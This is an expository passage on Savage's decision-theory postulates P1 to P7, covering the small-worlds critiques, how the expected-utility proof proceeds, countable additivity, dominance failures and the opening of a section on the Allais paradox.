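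P2 and P3 correspond to two versions of the businessman's reasoning. In the P2 version, learning who won may leave him unsure about taxes or interest rates, but he would still rather buy. In the P3 version, learning who won tells him exactly what he will get. With three candidates, he might need both kinds of reasoning. For example, a Republican win might leave him unsure about taxes, while a win for either of the others would leave no uncertainty about what he will get. P2 and P3 together permit this mixed reasoning, but neither does alone. Baccelli and Hartmann propose a combined condition as a formal statement of Savage's principle.

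They also found that P2 and P3 overlap. Given P2, Savage could have replaced P3 with a slightly stronger version of *obvious dominance*, which ranks f at least as high as g only when f's worst consequence is at least as good as g's best. But neither postulate implies the other. For example, a person whose ranking of consequences changes from state to state can satisfy P2 and violate P3. So anyone who doubts that reason requires the same ranking in every state also has grounds to doubt the dominance condition.

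### P4 and P5: betting on an egg

As with preference, Savage relied on choice rather than introspection to find out which of two events a person thinks more probable. He imagined a person holding a brown egg and a white egg. We offer her a dollar if the egg she picks turns out to be good, and promise to replace both with good eggs whatever happens, so that only the dollar is at stake. If she picks the brown egg, she thinks it more likely to be good than the white one. For the normative use of the theory, Savage was content to ask which egg she *would* pick.

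The method assumes that her pick doesn't depend on the prize. Write x ≻ y when she strictly prefers x to y. If x ≻ y and x′ ≻ y′, then P4 requires that

xAy ≽ xBy exactly when x′Ay′ ≽ x′By′.

Here x is the prize and y is what she gets if she loses. If A is the event that the brown egg is good and B the event that the white one is, she can't bet on A for a dollar and on B for a penny. Anyone who maximizes expected utility meets this requirement, because the expected utility of xAy minus that of xBy is

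(P(A) − P(B)) × (u(x) − u(y)).

The second factor is positive for any real prize, so only the probabilities affect which bet is better.

Savage thought it would be unreasonable to switch eggs because the prize had dropped from a dollar to a penny, but he saw that people might do so because the question may not be worth thinking about for a penny. He proposed to pretend that thinking takes no effort, though he admitted that this is far from true. The alternative was to treat thinking as another act that takes effort, but he suspected that this led to an endless regress, presumably because the person would also have to decide how long to think about how long to think.

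P5 requires that x ≻ y for at least one pair of consequences. Savage called it innocuous because a problem in which the person doesn't care what happens is too trivial to study. Without P5, she might be indifferent among all consequences, and then her choices would fit any probabilities.

### P6 and P7: fine divisions and endless lists

The first five postulates rank events by probability but don't determine numerical probabilities. De Finetti had obtained numbers by assuming that a person can divide the possibilities into as many equally probable events as she likes. She could do so if she were convinced that some coin was perfectly fair. Savage wanted an assumption that was easier to accept, though the one he chose turned out to be logically stronger.

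P6 applies whenever f ≻ g. Take any consequence x, however good or bad. There must be a way to divide the states into finitely many events E₁, …, Eₙ, each so unlikely that putting x in place of what either act gives there doesn't change her mind:

xEᵢf ≻ g and f ≻ xEᵢg, for every i.

Savage defended this postulate with the example of a coin. Suppose you give rain tomorrow a probability of 0.31 and snow 0.30, so you would rather bet on rain. If you toss a fair coin seven times, each of the 128 possible sequences of heads and tails has a probability of about 0.008, so you would still rather bet on rain than on "snow, or this particular sequence". The coin needn't be fair. If it lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of ten tosses is ten heads, with a probability of about 0.006. Savage thought you could always choose a coin and a number of tosses that made every sequence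 improbable enough to leave your preference unchanged.

P6 rules out consequences of infinite value. Savage mentioned Pascal, who held that salvation had such value. If x is salvation and a person values it infinitely, adding any nonzero chance of it to g makes g better than f, however finely she divides the states. Savage set theology aside and thought no act had infinite utility.

The mathematician Bernard Koopman, who worked on a related theory of probability, had a subtler reason to reject P6. Suppose a marksman fires at a wall. A given point on the bullet might strike a given line on the wall, although the probability is zero. Koopman held that this is still more probable than the bullet landing nowhere, which is impossible. P6 makes the two equally probable, since a person would pay nothing to bet on either. Savage didn't think reason or evidence could settle the matter, because real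 bullets and walls have dots and bands rather than ideal points and lines.

P7 is needed only for acts with infinitely many possible consequences. Under P7, if f ≽ g(s) for every state s, then f ≽ g, and if g(s) ≽ f for every s, then g ≽ f. For example, if a woman would rather have any of the prizes in a raffle than her bicycle, she should be willing to swap the bicycle for a ticket that is sure to win one of them. The postulate also covers preferences given an event. Savage thought P7 was within the spirit of the sure-thing principle.

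Savage showed that P7 doesn't follow from P1 to P6, though it may seem too obvious to need stating. In his example, utilities run from 0 up to, but not including, 1. A person scores each act by its expected utility plus a bonus equal to the probability of getting arbitrarily close to 1. The state is a whole number. Each number has probability zero, but the even numbers together have probability one half.

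- Act f gives 0 for an odd number and 1 − 1/n for an even number n. Its expected utility is ½ and its bonus is ½, so it scores 1.
- Act g gives ½ for an odd number and otherwise the same as f. Its expected utility is ¾ and its bonus is ½, so it scores 1.25.

She prefers g to f. But each consequence of g, if she were certain to get it, would score less than 1, so she prefers f to each of them. By P7, she should then like f at least as much as g.

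Savage and Peter Fishburn later discovered, to Savage's surprise, that the seven postulates together imply that utility has an upper and a lower limit. This conflicts with how statisticians often set the penalty for an estimate, as the square of its error, which has no upper limit. Savage treated such penalties as a convenient approximation, harmless when very large errors are improbable enough.

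### Which of them reason demands

P1 to P4 and P7 hold for everyone who maximizes expected utility, whatever her probabilities and utilities. P5 holds for all of these people except those who are indifferent among all outcomes. P6 is more restrictive. A cook who recognizes only two states can't divide them any further, so she will generally violate P6 even if she maximizes expected utility, and she has made no mistake. *Comment on Peter C. Fishburn, "The Axioms of Subjective Probability"* (1986) uses the term *structural axioms* for conditions that help make a set of axioms simple and sufficient for a theorem without being necessary. P6 is a structural axiom about how rich the person's set of states is.

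Among the others, transitivity, P2, P3 and P4 are the most plausible requirements of rationality, although P3 and P4 depend on describing consequences in the right way. P7 applies the same kind of reasoning as P2, but only to infinite cases that hardly anyone has firm opinions about. Completeness is harder to justify than transitivity, though Savage put them in the same postulate, because someone who can't compare two careers has not contradicted herself. Yet much of the mathematics depends on completeness, and without it there need not be a single probability for each event.

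### Small worlds

Savage used two proverbs to discuss how much of life the postulates cover, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its logical extreme, the first would require a person to consider every possible policy for the rest of her life, in every detail and for every state of the world, and choose one now. He called this "utterly ridiculous" because nobody could come close to doing it, and people can't even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way.

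Still, Savage built his theory on the proverb "look before you leap." He meant the theory for *small worlds*, parts of the world small enough to look over before acting. People who put off crossing a bridge until they come to it are isolating such a part. *Making decisions in large worlds* calls a world small if you can always look before you leap, and large if there are some bridges that you can't cross in advance. Savage could not state a sharp rule for choosing a small world, and suspected that the choice was a matter of judgment and experience.

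Savage tried to work out when a small world gives the right answers. Jones can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for $1,000, or keep the money. His small world treats these as three certain consequences, but their value depends on events it leaves out. The convertible is worth its fragility only if he gets his vacation somewhere warm, and he will regret buying either car if someone in his family falls ill. Each consequence in Jones's small world is therefore an act in the *grand world*, which contains everything that matters to him, and each small-world state is an event in the grand world.

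If Jones's grand-world preferences satisfy the postulates, P1 and P2 hold automatically in his small world, and so does P7 if the small world has only finitely many consequences. P3, P4 and P6 may fail, though Savage thought this could usually be fixed by making the small world somewhat larger. But even a small world that satisfies all seven postulates can give the wrong probabilities. Savage called any small world that satisfies them a *pseudo-microcosm*, and called it a *microcosm* if its probabilities and utilities also match those of the grand world.

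Suppose a woman thinks high inflation next year is exactly as likely as not. A prize of $1,000 would add 12 to her utility if prices are stable but only 4 if they soar, an average of 8. In her small world, the prize is "$1,000" whether or not prices soar.

| | High inflation | Stable prices |
|---|---|---|
| Her probability in the grand world | ½ | ½ |
| Utility added by the prize | 4 | 12 |
| Probability inferred from her small-world bets | ½ × 4/8 = ¼ | ½ × 12/8 = ¾ |

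She would rather bet on stable prices, because the money is worth more then. If the value of other prizes varies in the same proportion, and she can toss coins to satisfy P6, her bets meet all seven postulates. An observer who sees only the small world will conclude that she thinks stable prices are three times as likely as inflation. The observer will infer her utilities correctly, which Savage found somewhat surprising, but will get her probabilities wrong. The inferred probabilities are correct if the average difference in value between any two small-world consequences is the same whichever small-world event happens.

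A lottery passes this test because the ticket drawn has no effect on what a car is worth to Jones. In general, though, applying the test requires knowledge of the grand world, which the small world was supposed to make unnecessary. Savage thought there was only a remote chance of being misled by a pseudo-microcosm, but he called his lack of a usable criterion "ground for caution". I would put more weight on the caution, since inflation, illness and war all change what money is worth, and people want to insure against them.

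### Found or constructed?

Savage's test assumes that the person already has a grand-world ranking of acts for the small-world ranking to match. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argued that people construct their probabilities and preferences, and the small worlds in which they form them. Experiments had already shown that people often violate the postulates, but the usual reply was that this doesn't matter to a theory of how people *ought* to choose. Shafer disagreed because he thought Savage's normative argument itself relied on assumptions the experiments had refuted.

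Shafer describes an expected utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares a person's problem to that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The analogy may or may not be convincing, and it is presumably closer for an insurer with long records than for someone choosing a career. Where it is weak, another kind of argument may give the person a better reason for a choice. In the 1988 reprint of *Savage Revisited*, Shafer granted that Savage's theory had once helped to free subjective judgment from an exaggerated attachment to frequencies. But he thought the claim that it was the *only* normative theory had since become an obstacle to developing alternatives.

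A defender of Savage can accept much of this. If people construct their preferences, they can use the postulates as a guide in doing so, which is close to how Savage said he used them. Shafer's objection is stronger against the claim that anyone who violates a postulate has contradicted herself, because a person who had no settled preferences beforehand may have had nothing to contradict.

Kim (2012) develops the constructive view further in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*. Kim argues that the theory applies only in small worlds, that no small world captures everything relevant, and that people build a small world for each decision by judging what matters to their goal. Which preferences are rational may then differ from one decision to another.

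### Binmore's case against large worlds

In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, the economist Ken Binmore (2017) accepts the theory only for small worlds, and compares economists who apply it to all decisions with people who think the earth is flat. Euclid's axioms work well for a triangle drawn in a field, whose angles add up to 180 degrees as nearly as anyone can measure, but they fail for one drawn across a continent, whose angles add up to more.

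Binmore asks why anyone should want to be consistent. Physicists know that quantum theory and relativity conflict where they overlap, and they keep both because each makes accurate predictions in its own domain. Savage's postulates require consistency but don't require accuracy. Binmore thinks Savage valued consistency because of the work a person does to reach it. She asks herself what she would believe after each thing she might learn, finds that her answers don't fit together, and revises them until they do.

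Suppose the cook is 90 percent sure that an egg is good, and she can test it in water. She thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it will float. If it floated, she would be only 50 percent sure that it was good, and if it sank, 95 percent sure. These opinions are inconsistent, because 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.86, so she has to change at least one of them. She might lower her first figure to 86 percent, or decide on reflection that the chance of floating is only one in nine, which brings the average back to 90 percent. Either way, her final probabilities reflect what she thinks about the test as well as her first impression of the egg.

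On this account the prior comes last. Once all her opinions about what she would believe later are consistent, a single prior summarizes them, and calculating from it merely saves her from remembering them all. Binmore points out that many economists instead start with a prior and treat the calculation as the whole of rational learning.

In a large world, the decision maker can't do the preparatory work because she can't list what she might learn. Binmore's examples include the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and Newton, whom nobody blames for failing to consider that velocities near the speed of light don't simply add. When something happens that she had never thought through, she has good reason to think again, and may reverse her view of which of two events is more probable. A rule that tied her to her old probabilities would stop her from using what she just worked out.

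This is a strong argument against treating the theory as a complete account of learning, but as history it goes a little beyond what Savage wrote. Savage ridiculed the idea that a person could plan a whole life in advance, but he kept the single grand decision as the idealization that guided his argument, and he didn't claim that the postulates would be false of someone who could make it. The idea that people revise their opinions until they fit is also Binmore's own reading of Savage, which he supports with a 1957 summary of Savage's views by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

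Binmore's objection does not apply to statisticians who use a prior because similar priors have worked well in similar problems, or to the use of the theory in games, which he counts as small worlds almost by definition.

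## How the postulates produce a probability and a utility

Savage's proof starts with a person's preferences between bets, which P1 to P5 turn into a ranking of events by how probable the person finds them. P6 turns the ranking into numerical probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then supplies a utility for acts with finitely many consequences, and P7 extends the result to other acts. One technical drawback of Savage's theorem is that a person who satisfies all seven postulates can be indifferent between two acts even when one is better in every state.

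### From bets to a ranking of events

P5 guarantees that there is a prize x and a worse consequence y. A person finds event A *at least as probable as* event B if she likes a bet that gives x when A occurs and y otherwise at least as much as the same bet on B, that is, if xAy ≽ xBy. By P4, this ranking doesn't depend on which prize we use. By P1, she can compare any two events, and the comparisons are transitive.

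To count as a ranking by probability, this ranking must be additive. If C can't happen together with A or with B, then A must be at least as probable as B exactly when "A or C" is at least as probable as "B or C". P2 guarantees this. The bets xAy and xBy both give y if C happens. Changing that y to x in both turns them into bets on "A or C" and "B or C". Both bets still give the same prize if C happens, so by P2 the change can't affect which bet is better. The four horse-race tickets in the last section were an example, with a win for horse 3 as C.

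The proof also needs a way to add one comparison to another. Suppose A₁ is at least as probable as B₁, and A₂ is at least as probable as B₂. If A₁ and A₂ can't both happen, and B₁ and B₂ can't both happen, then "A₁ or A₂" is at least as probable as "B₁ or B₂". When A₁ and B₂ don't overlap, we can start with "B₁ or B₂", replace B₁ with A₁, and then replace B₂ with A₂. Neither step makes the event less probable. When A₁ and B₂ overlap in an event Q, we leave Q out of B₂ for the first replacement and out of A₁ for the second, and put it back at the end.

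A ranking with these properties still doesn't determine the probabilities. Suppose she finds horse 1 more likely to win than horse 2, horse 2 more likely than horse 3, and a win for horse 2 or 3 more likely than a win for horse 1. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 fit this ranking, and so do 0.45, 0.3 and 0.25. In 1954 Savage did not know whether every such ranking over finitely many states had a probability that fitted it. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959 that some do not.

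### From the ranking to numbers

Suppose she tosses a coin ten times and finds all 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails equally probable. Because comparisons of probability are additive, any 614 sequences are together as probable as any other 614, so we can measure other events by the number of sequences they match. To measure her probability of rain tomorrow, we ask whether she would rather win a prize if it rains or if one of a given set of sequences comes up, and we enlarge the set until she stops choosing rain. If she finds rain at least as probable as 614 sequences but less probable than 615, her probability of rain is between 614/1,024 and 615/1,024, or between 0.5996 and 0.6006.

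More tosses give a finer ruler.

| Tosses | Possible sequences | Rain is at least as probable as | Bounds on P(rain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 614 sequences | 0.59961 to 0.60059 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 1,228 sequences | 0.59961 to 0.60010 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,457 sequences | 0.59985 to 0.60010 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 629,145 sequences | 0.5999994 to 0.6000004 |

Each extra toss splits every sequence into two, so the lower bound never falls, the upper bound never rises, and the gap between them halves. P(rain), here 0.6, is the only number that stays between the bounds however many tosses she makes.

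Probabilities defined this way are additive. Suppose she finds snow at least as probable as 204 of the 1,024 sequences but less probable than 205, and is sure that it won't both rain and snow. Then "rain or snow" is at least as probable as 818 sequences and less probable than 820. So P(rain or snow) differs from P(rain) + P(snow) by less than 2/1,024, and this bound shrinks to zero as the number of sequences grows. P is also unique, because any probability that matches her ranking must give each sequence 1/1,024 and therefore lie between the same bounds.

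Savage used P6 to prove that a person can split any event into two equally probable halves, without assuming that she believes in a fair coin. She sorts small pieces of the event into two groups and holds back a remainder large enough to make either group the more probable one if added to it. She then divides the remainder in the same way, and so on. The remainder eventually becomes less probable than any given event that isn't null, so the two groups are equally probable in the limit. By halving the parts again, she can get 4 equally probable events, then 8, and so on through the powers of two. She can also find, inside any event, a part with any smaller probability.

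P6 also ensures that the numbers preserve every strict comparison. If she finds A more probable than B, she can divide the states so finely that B together with any one piece is still less probable than A. At least one of these pieces adds something non-null to B, so P(A) is greater than P(B).

Conditional probabilities need no further assumption. By P2, an agent ranks A above B given some event D exactly when she ranks "A and D" above "B and D". The ratio P(A and D)/P(D) is the only probability that fits this ranking, so it is her probability of A given D. Savage used it to represent learning from experience.

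### From acts to lotteries

Once events have probabilities, we need to show that the decision maker cares only about the probability of each consequence, not about which events produce it. We can then treat any act with finitely many consequences as a lottery.

Suppose the cook's breakfast depends on the suit of a card. She gets pancakes for a heart, waffles for a spade and toast for a diamond or a club, and she considers the four suits equally probable. A second act swaps the pancakes and the waffles. By P2 we can ignore diamonds and clubs when comparing the two acts, since she gets toast either way. If she prefers waffles to pancakes, she is choosing whether to stake the waffles on a spade or a heart, and she is indifferent because the suits are equally probable. Repeated swaps show that she is indifferent between any two acts that give the same consequences with the same probabilities.

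Her preferences over these lotteries also meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's three conditions. Ordering comes from P1, and continuity comes from P6, because adding a small enough chance of any consequence to either of two lotteries leaves a strict preference between them unchanged.

Independence comes mainly from P2. Suppose she compares a ¼ chance of lottery L with a ¼ chance of lottery M, where both give lottery N otherwise. P2 lets us ignore N, so her preference depends only on how she ranks L and M given some event of probability ¼. Because only probabilities matter, she must rank L and M the same way given each of four such events that together cover all the states. By the businessman's reasoning about the election, she also ranks them that way overall. P6 extends the argument to probabilities that don't divide evenly into 1.

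Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem now gives her a utility. Her probabilities are already fixed, so only the utility's zero and unit are arbitrary.

Acts with infinitely many consequences require P7. Suppose a payment depends on the exact temperature at noon, and its utility always lies between 0 and 10. Divide this range into 1,000 bands of width 0.01, and divide the states into 1,000 events according to the band they lead to. Applying P7 within each event shows that the act is at least as good as one that yields the utility at the bottom of each event's band, and no better than one that yields the utility at the top. These two acts are lotteries whose expected utilities differ by 0.01, and narrower bands make this difference as small as we like. So she ranks acts with infinitely many consequences by expected utility too.

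In Pawitan and Lee's statement of the complete theorem, a person's preferences satisfy P1 to P7 if and only if there is a unique probability P and a bounded utility u such that she ranks acts by expected utility. They require P to be finitely additive and *non-atomic*, meaning that any event with positive probability contains a less probable event that also has positive probability. In *Clarification of some mathematical misunderstandings about Savage's foundations of statistics, 1954* (1993), the decision theorist Peter Wakker shows that non-atomicity is slightly too weak. He constructs a non-atomic probability that violates P6, and a second probability that ranks all events in the same order as the first. Uniqueness requires the stronger property that each event contains an event of every smaller probability.

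Pawitan and Lee add that, in practice, people use the theorem in reverse. A Bayesian statistician usually starts with a prior and a utility and works out which preferences they imply.

### A proof without the detour

Savage first turned uncertainty into lotteries with known probabilities so that he could use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, prove expected utility without this detour. They keep P1 to P5 and replace P6 with two conditions that follow from it:

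- *Archimedeanity*: there is no infinite sequence of non-overlapping, equally probable events that aren't null.
- *Solvability*: if improving a consequence throughout event B turns an act from worse than g to better than g, then improving it on some part of B makes the act exactly as good as g.

They use a small event as the unit for measuring probability. Solvability lets them mark off more events that are equally probable, and the Archimedean condition means they must eventually stop, with a remainder less probable than the unit. If they mark off 1,024 events, and rain is at least as probable as 614 of them together but less probable than 615, its probability lies between 614/1,025 and 615/1,024. These bounds are a little wider than those from the fair coin because the remainder's probability is unknown.

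For utility, they replace each consequence with a gamble between the best and the worst, as in the earlier proof for lotteries, but they do this directly with events. Take the cook with the doubtful egg, who gives it a probability of 0.8 of being good. On a scale from 0 to 1, breaking it into the saucer has a utility of 0.9 if the egg is good and 0.7 if it is rotten. Let a spinner pick out nine-tenths of the event that the egg is good, and give her the best breakfast there and the worst on the remaining tenth. She finds this exactly as good as what it replaces. Do the same with seven-tenths of the event that the egg is rotten. P2 ensures that neither replacement affects the other. She now has the best breakfast with probability

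0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86,

and the worst otherwise. Breaking the egg into the bowl gives the best breakfast with probability 0.8, so the saucer is better. The hardest step is to show that a consequence worth a 0.9 chance of the best overall is worth the same chance within every event. Abdellaoui and Wakker prove it by dividing events into many equally probable pieces.

Their theorem is more general than Savage's for acts with finitely many consequences, and his result follows from it. It covers some cases that violate P6, such as a finite number of equally probable states, but only if the person cares about no more than two levels of consequence. It still doesn't cover the cook's original problem, which has two unequally probable states and six consequences. Solvability remains a structural axiom about how finely she can divide events.

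Abdellaoui and Wakker also mention Lorenz Hartmann's surprising result that P3 follows from Savage's other postulates if the theory includes P7 and acts with infinitely many consequences. *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* offers another way to derive utilities without von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries.

### Infinitely many states, but limited utility

Under Savage's postulates, every event of positive probability has a part exactly half as probable. A single state has no such part, so its probability must be zero. Finitely many zeros can't add up to 1, so there must be infinitely many states. Wakker shows that the states can still form a list, like the whole numbers or the fractions between 0 and 1. Franz Dietrich of the Paris School of Economics points out that the postulates can hold with as few as two consequences.

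Utility must also have an upper and a lower limit, as Fishburn and Savage discovered. We can see why with a version of the St. Petersburg game. Suppose there were no upper limit. Then we could find consequences worth at least 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. For simplicity, suppose they are worth exactly that much. Toss a fair coin until it lands heads, and let act f give the consequence worth 2ⁿ if the first head comes on toss n. (If it never comes, she gets the consequence worth 2.)

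We can replace whatever f gives her after the first N tosses with the consequence worth 2. By P7 this can't make the act better, but the new act's expected utility is still more than N, because each of the first N tosses contributes ½ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1. N can be as large as we like, so she prefers f to every consequence.

Now let f′ be the same as f except that a head on the first toss gives 4 instead of 2. She strictly prefers f′, because it is better on an event of probability one half and the same otherwise. But she also prefers f to every consequence that f′ could give, so by P7 she must like f at least as much as f′. This is a contradiction, so utility must have an upper limit. The same argument with losses gives a lower limit.

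So someone who thinks that each additional life saved is worth as much as the last, however many are saved, violates at least one postulate. We could conclude that she is irrational or that the postulates are too strong. I find the second conclusion more plausible, because nothing in the usual arguments for P1 to P6 suggests that the value of saving lives must have a limit. The argument also relies on Savage's assumption that she ranks every function from states to consequences, including this endless game, and on P7, which is less compelling in infinite cases than in a raffle. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker, 1993) develops the theory for utilities without a limit.

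### Adding up infinitely many zeros

A probability is *finitely additive* if, for any finite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. It is *countably additive* if this also holds for any infinite list of such events. Most of modern probability theory assumes countable additivity, but Savage's postulates guarantee only finite additivity.

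The difference between finite and countable additivity matters for a lottery over all the whole numbers in which every number is equally likely. If each number had the same positive probability, the total would be infinite, so each must have probability zero. Countable additivity would then make the total zero instead of 1, which rules the lottery out, but finite additivity allows it. Stinchcombe (1997), in *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities*, constructs the lottery by taking a fair lottery on the numbers 1 to N and letting N grow. The even numbers get probability ½, the multiples of 7 get 1/7, and the powers of 2 get zero. For sets whose share of the numbers doesn't converge as N grows, a theorem guarantees that probabilities can be assigned consistently.

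De Finetti thought a formal axiom shouldn't rule out such a lottery. But Howson (2024) notes in *Beyond finite additivity* that there is a Dutch book argument for countable additivity. Someone who gives each number probability zero should be willing to sell, for nothing, a ticket that pays $1 if that number comes up. If she sells a ticket on every number, she is certain to lose $1. De Finetti's definition of coherence avoids this only because it is limited to finite collections of bets.

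Savage did not make countable additivity a postulate because he knew of no argument that violating it was unreasonable. He also had a mathematical reason, which the philosopher Yang Liu discusses in *Countable additivity, idealization, and conceptual realism*. Savage counted every set of states as an event. If the states are the points between 0 and 1, a finitely additive probability can give each interval its length and still assign a probability to every set of points, but he understood that a countably additive one could not. Wakker shows that if we accept the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about the sizes of infinite sets, no countably additive probability can meet Savage's conditions on all sets of states. Without the hypothesis, such probabilities might exist, but no one could construct them.

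### Better in every state, but no better overall

Let the states be the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with probability zero, and let utility equal the amount of money won. Act f pays $1/n in state n, and act g pays nothing.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 1,000 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | $1 | $0.50 | $0.33… | $0.001 | 0 |
| g | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | 0 |

Act f pays more than a tenth of a cent only in states 1 to 999, which together have probability zero, so its expected utility is at most 0.001. The same argument works for any smaller positive amount, so the expected utility of f is zero. She is indifferent between f and g, although f pays more in every state.

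This does not contradict the dominance condition that Savage could have used instead of P3, because that condition covers only acts with finitely many consequences. Wakker (1993), in *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance*, proves that strict dominance always holds for such acts. Weak dominance holds for all acts, so she never strictly prefers an act that is worse in every state. But strict dominance usually fails when the utilities include an interval of values, and she is then willing to exchange an act for one that is worse in every state.

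The 2026 post *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, based on joint proofs with Jingni Yang, generalizes the result. If the states form an infinite list, no preferences can satisfy both P1 to P7 and strict dominance. This also holds for larger sets of states if one assumes the axiom of constructibility, an additional axiom of set theory under which every set is built by a definite step-by-step construction. A later version, *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts EU Maxima*, specifies that the consequences form an interval of real numbers.

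The proof extends the 1/n example. It uses an event of positive probability that divides into an infinite list of null pieces. Each piece gets a bonus, and the utility of the bonuses shrinks toward zero down the list. Any finite number of pieces together have probability zero, and setting aside enough of them makes the remaining bonuses as small as we like, so the expected utility doesn't change. Earlier examples used particular probabilities, but this proof applies to every probability that Savage's theorem can produce in these settings.

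We might dismiss the problem as a product of infinitely small prizes. Stinchcombe observes that f barely dominates g, since for any amount we name, f's advantage over g is smaller than that amount with probability 1. The example would disappear if the smallest possible prize were a cent and there were also a largest prize.

But an example by Teddy Seidenfeld and Mark Schervish, which Stinchcombe also discusses, needs only three consequences. How a machine picks a whole number depends on the toss of a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the machine picks 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼, 3 with probability ⅛, and so on. If it lands heads, the machine does the same half the time, and otherwise uses the lottery in which every number has probability zero. Suppose the machine shows 3. The probability of tails and a 3 is ½ × ⅛ = 1/16, and the probability of heads and a 3 is ½ × ½ × ⅛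 = 1/32, because the lottery adds nothing. So the probability of heads is now ⅓, and it would be ⅓ whatever number appeared.

Suppose she can choose between a utility of 35 for certain and a gamble worth 0 if the coin landed heads and 60 if it landed tails. Before she sees the number, she values the gamble at 30, so she will pay a little to exchange it for the certain 35. Once she sees the number, whichever it is, she will value the gamble at 40 and pay to get it back, and she knows this in advance. After both trades she has the gamble she started with and less money. This example is harder to dismiss than the tie between f and g, because the prizes are ordinary and the loss is certain.

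### Countable additivity on fewer events

Savage wrote that he could have considered only some sets of states as events, and he thought it "a little more graceful" not to compare the most bizarre sets. The Banach–Tarski paradox gives a reason to leave those sets out, since a person who assigned a probability to every set of points in a cube couldn't treat all sets of the same shape and size as equally probable.

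In 1964, the statistician Cesareo Villegas found a condition that makes probability countably additive when the events form a *σ-algebra*, a collection that includes the complement of each of its events and the union of any sequence of them. The economist Kenneth Arrow then used Villegas's result in his version of Savage's theorem. Abdellaoui and Wakker give a similar condition, which they call *set continuity*. It requires that if a sequence of events shrinks and no state belongs to all of them, a bet on these events eventually becomes worse than any given act that is better than losing the bet.

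The lottery over the whole numbers violates this condition. Consider bets that pay $1 if the number is greater than 10, greater than 100, greater than 1,000 and so on. No number is greater than all of these limits, but each bet wins with probability 1, so none is worse than 50 cents for certain. If we impose set continuity and keep P6, there must be too many states to list, even in an infinite list. The states could be, for example, all the endless sequences of heads and tails.

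Countable additivity restores strict dominance. Suppose f is better than g throughout an event of positive probability and never worse elsewhere. The states in that event can be grouped by whether f adds more than 1 unit of utility, between ½ and 1, between ¼ and ½, and so on. By countable additivity, if every group had probability zero, the whole event would too. So at least one group has positive probability, and f has the higher expected utility.

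Besides adding dominance as an axiom, *Savage Without Monotonicity*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, lists restrictions on the acts, the consequences or the states as ways to block the failure. Stinchcombe instead keeps the original preferences and embeds the states in a larger set, on which probability is countably additive. In the 1/n example, the new states lie beyond all the whole numbers and carry all the probability. Both f and g yield zero there, except perhaps on an event of probability zero, so the tie is no longer puzzling. But it is hard to say what the new states are, and probability is still undefined for some sets of them.

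Villegas's approach is simpler, but it gives up Savage's requirement that a person rank every conceivable act. Stinchcombe points out that the restriction is mild in one respect, because changing what an allowed act gives in any single state normally produces another allowed act. Economists lose little, since nobody has to choose between acts that depend on sets no one can describe. The restriction matters more to anyone who wants to claim that rationality requires a complete ranking of all possible acts. Utility must still be bounded under Villegas's approach, because the St. Petersburg argument works just as well with countable additivity.

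## Allais, Ellsberg and tests of the axioms on people

Savage wanted people to test his postulates against their own preferences. In the decade around the publication of his book, Allais and Ellsberg each devised hypothetical choices in which many people, including Savage, violated the postulates. Both sets of choices challenge P2, the postulate that a choice between two acts should not depend on states in which they give the same consequence.

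### A hundred lottery tickets

The French economist Maurice Allais put his questions to Savage at a conference in Paris in May 1952, and Savage discussed one of Allais's examples in *The Foundations of Statistics*. In this example, a lottery draws one of 100 numbered tickets at random. A person chooses between Gambles 1 and 2, and separately between Gambles 3 and 4.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
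|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1, which guarantees $500,000, to Gamble 2, which is worth $695,000 on average, because Gamble 2 carries a 1 percent risk of getting nothing. Many of the same people prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because its prize is five times as large and its 10 percent chance of winning is nearly as good as Gamble 3's 11 percent.

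Expected utility allows either preference, since a person may be as cautious about money as she likes, but it doesn't allow both. Give $0 a utility of 0 and $2,500,000 a utility of 1, and let v be the utility of $500,000. She prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 only if

v > 0.1 + 0.89v, and therefore v > 10/11.

She prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 only if

0.1 > 0.11v, and therefore v < 10/11.

The table shows the conflict with P2. Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do Gambles 3 and 4. If we cover that column, the two choices are identical, so under P2 someone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 should also prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4.

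Savage admitted that he had immediately preferred Gambles 1 and 4 and still felt drawn to both. When he looked at the choices in this table, he saw that his choice would make no difference if the draw produced a ticket from 12 to 100, so he considered only the other eleven tickets. Both choices then depended on whether he would give up $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He would not, so he kept his preference for Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

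Savage thought he had corrected an error. He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is considering adding a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41. The difference seems trifling until the man reflects that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car.

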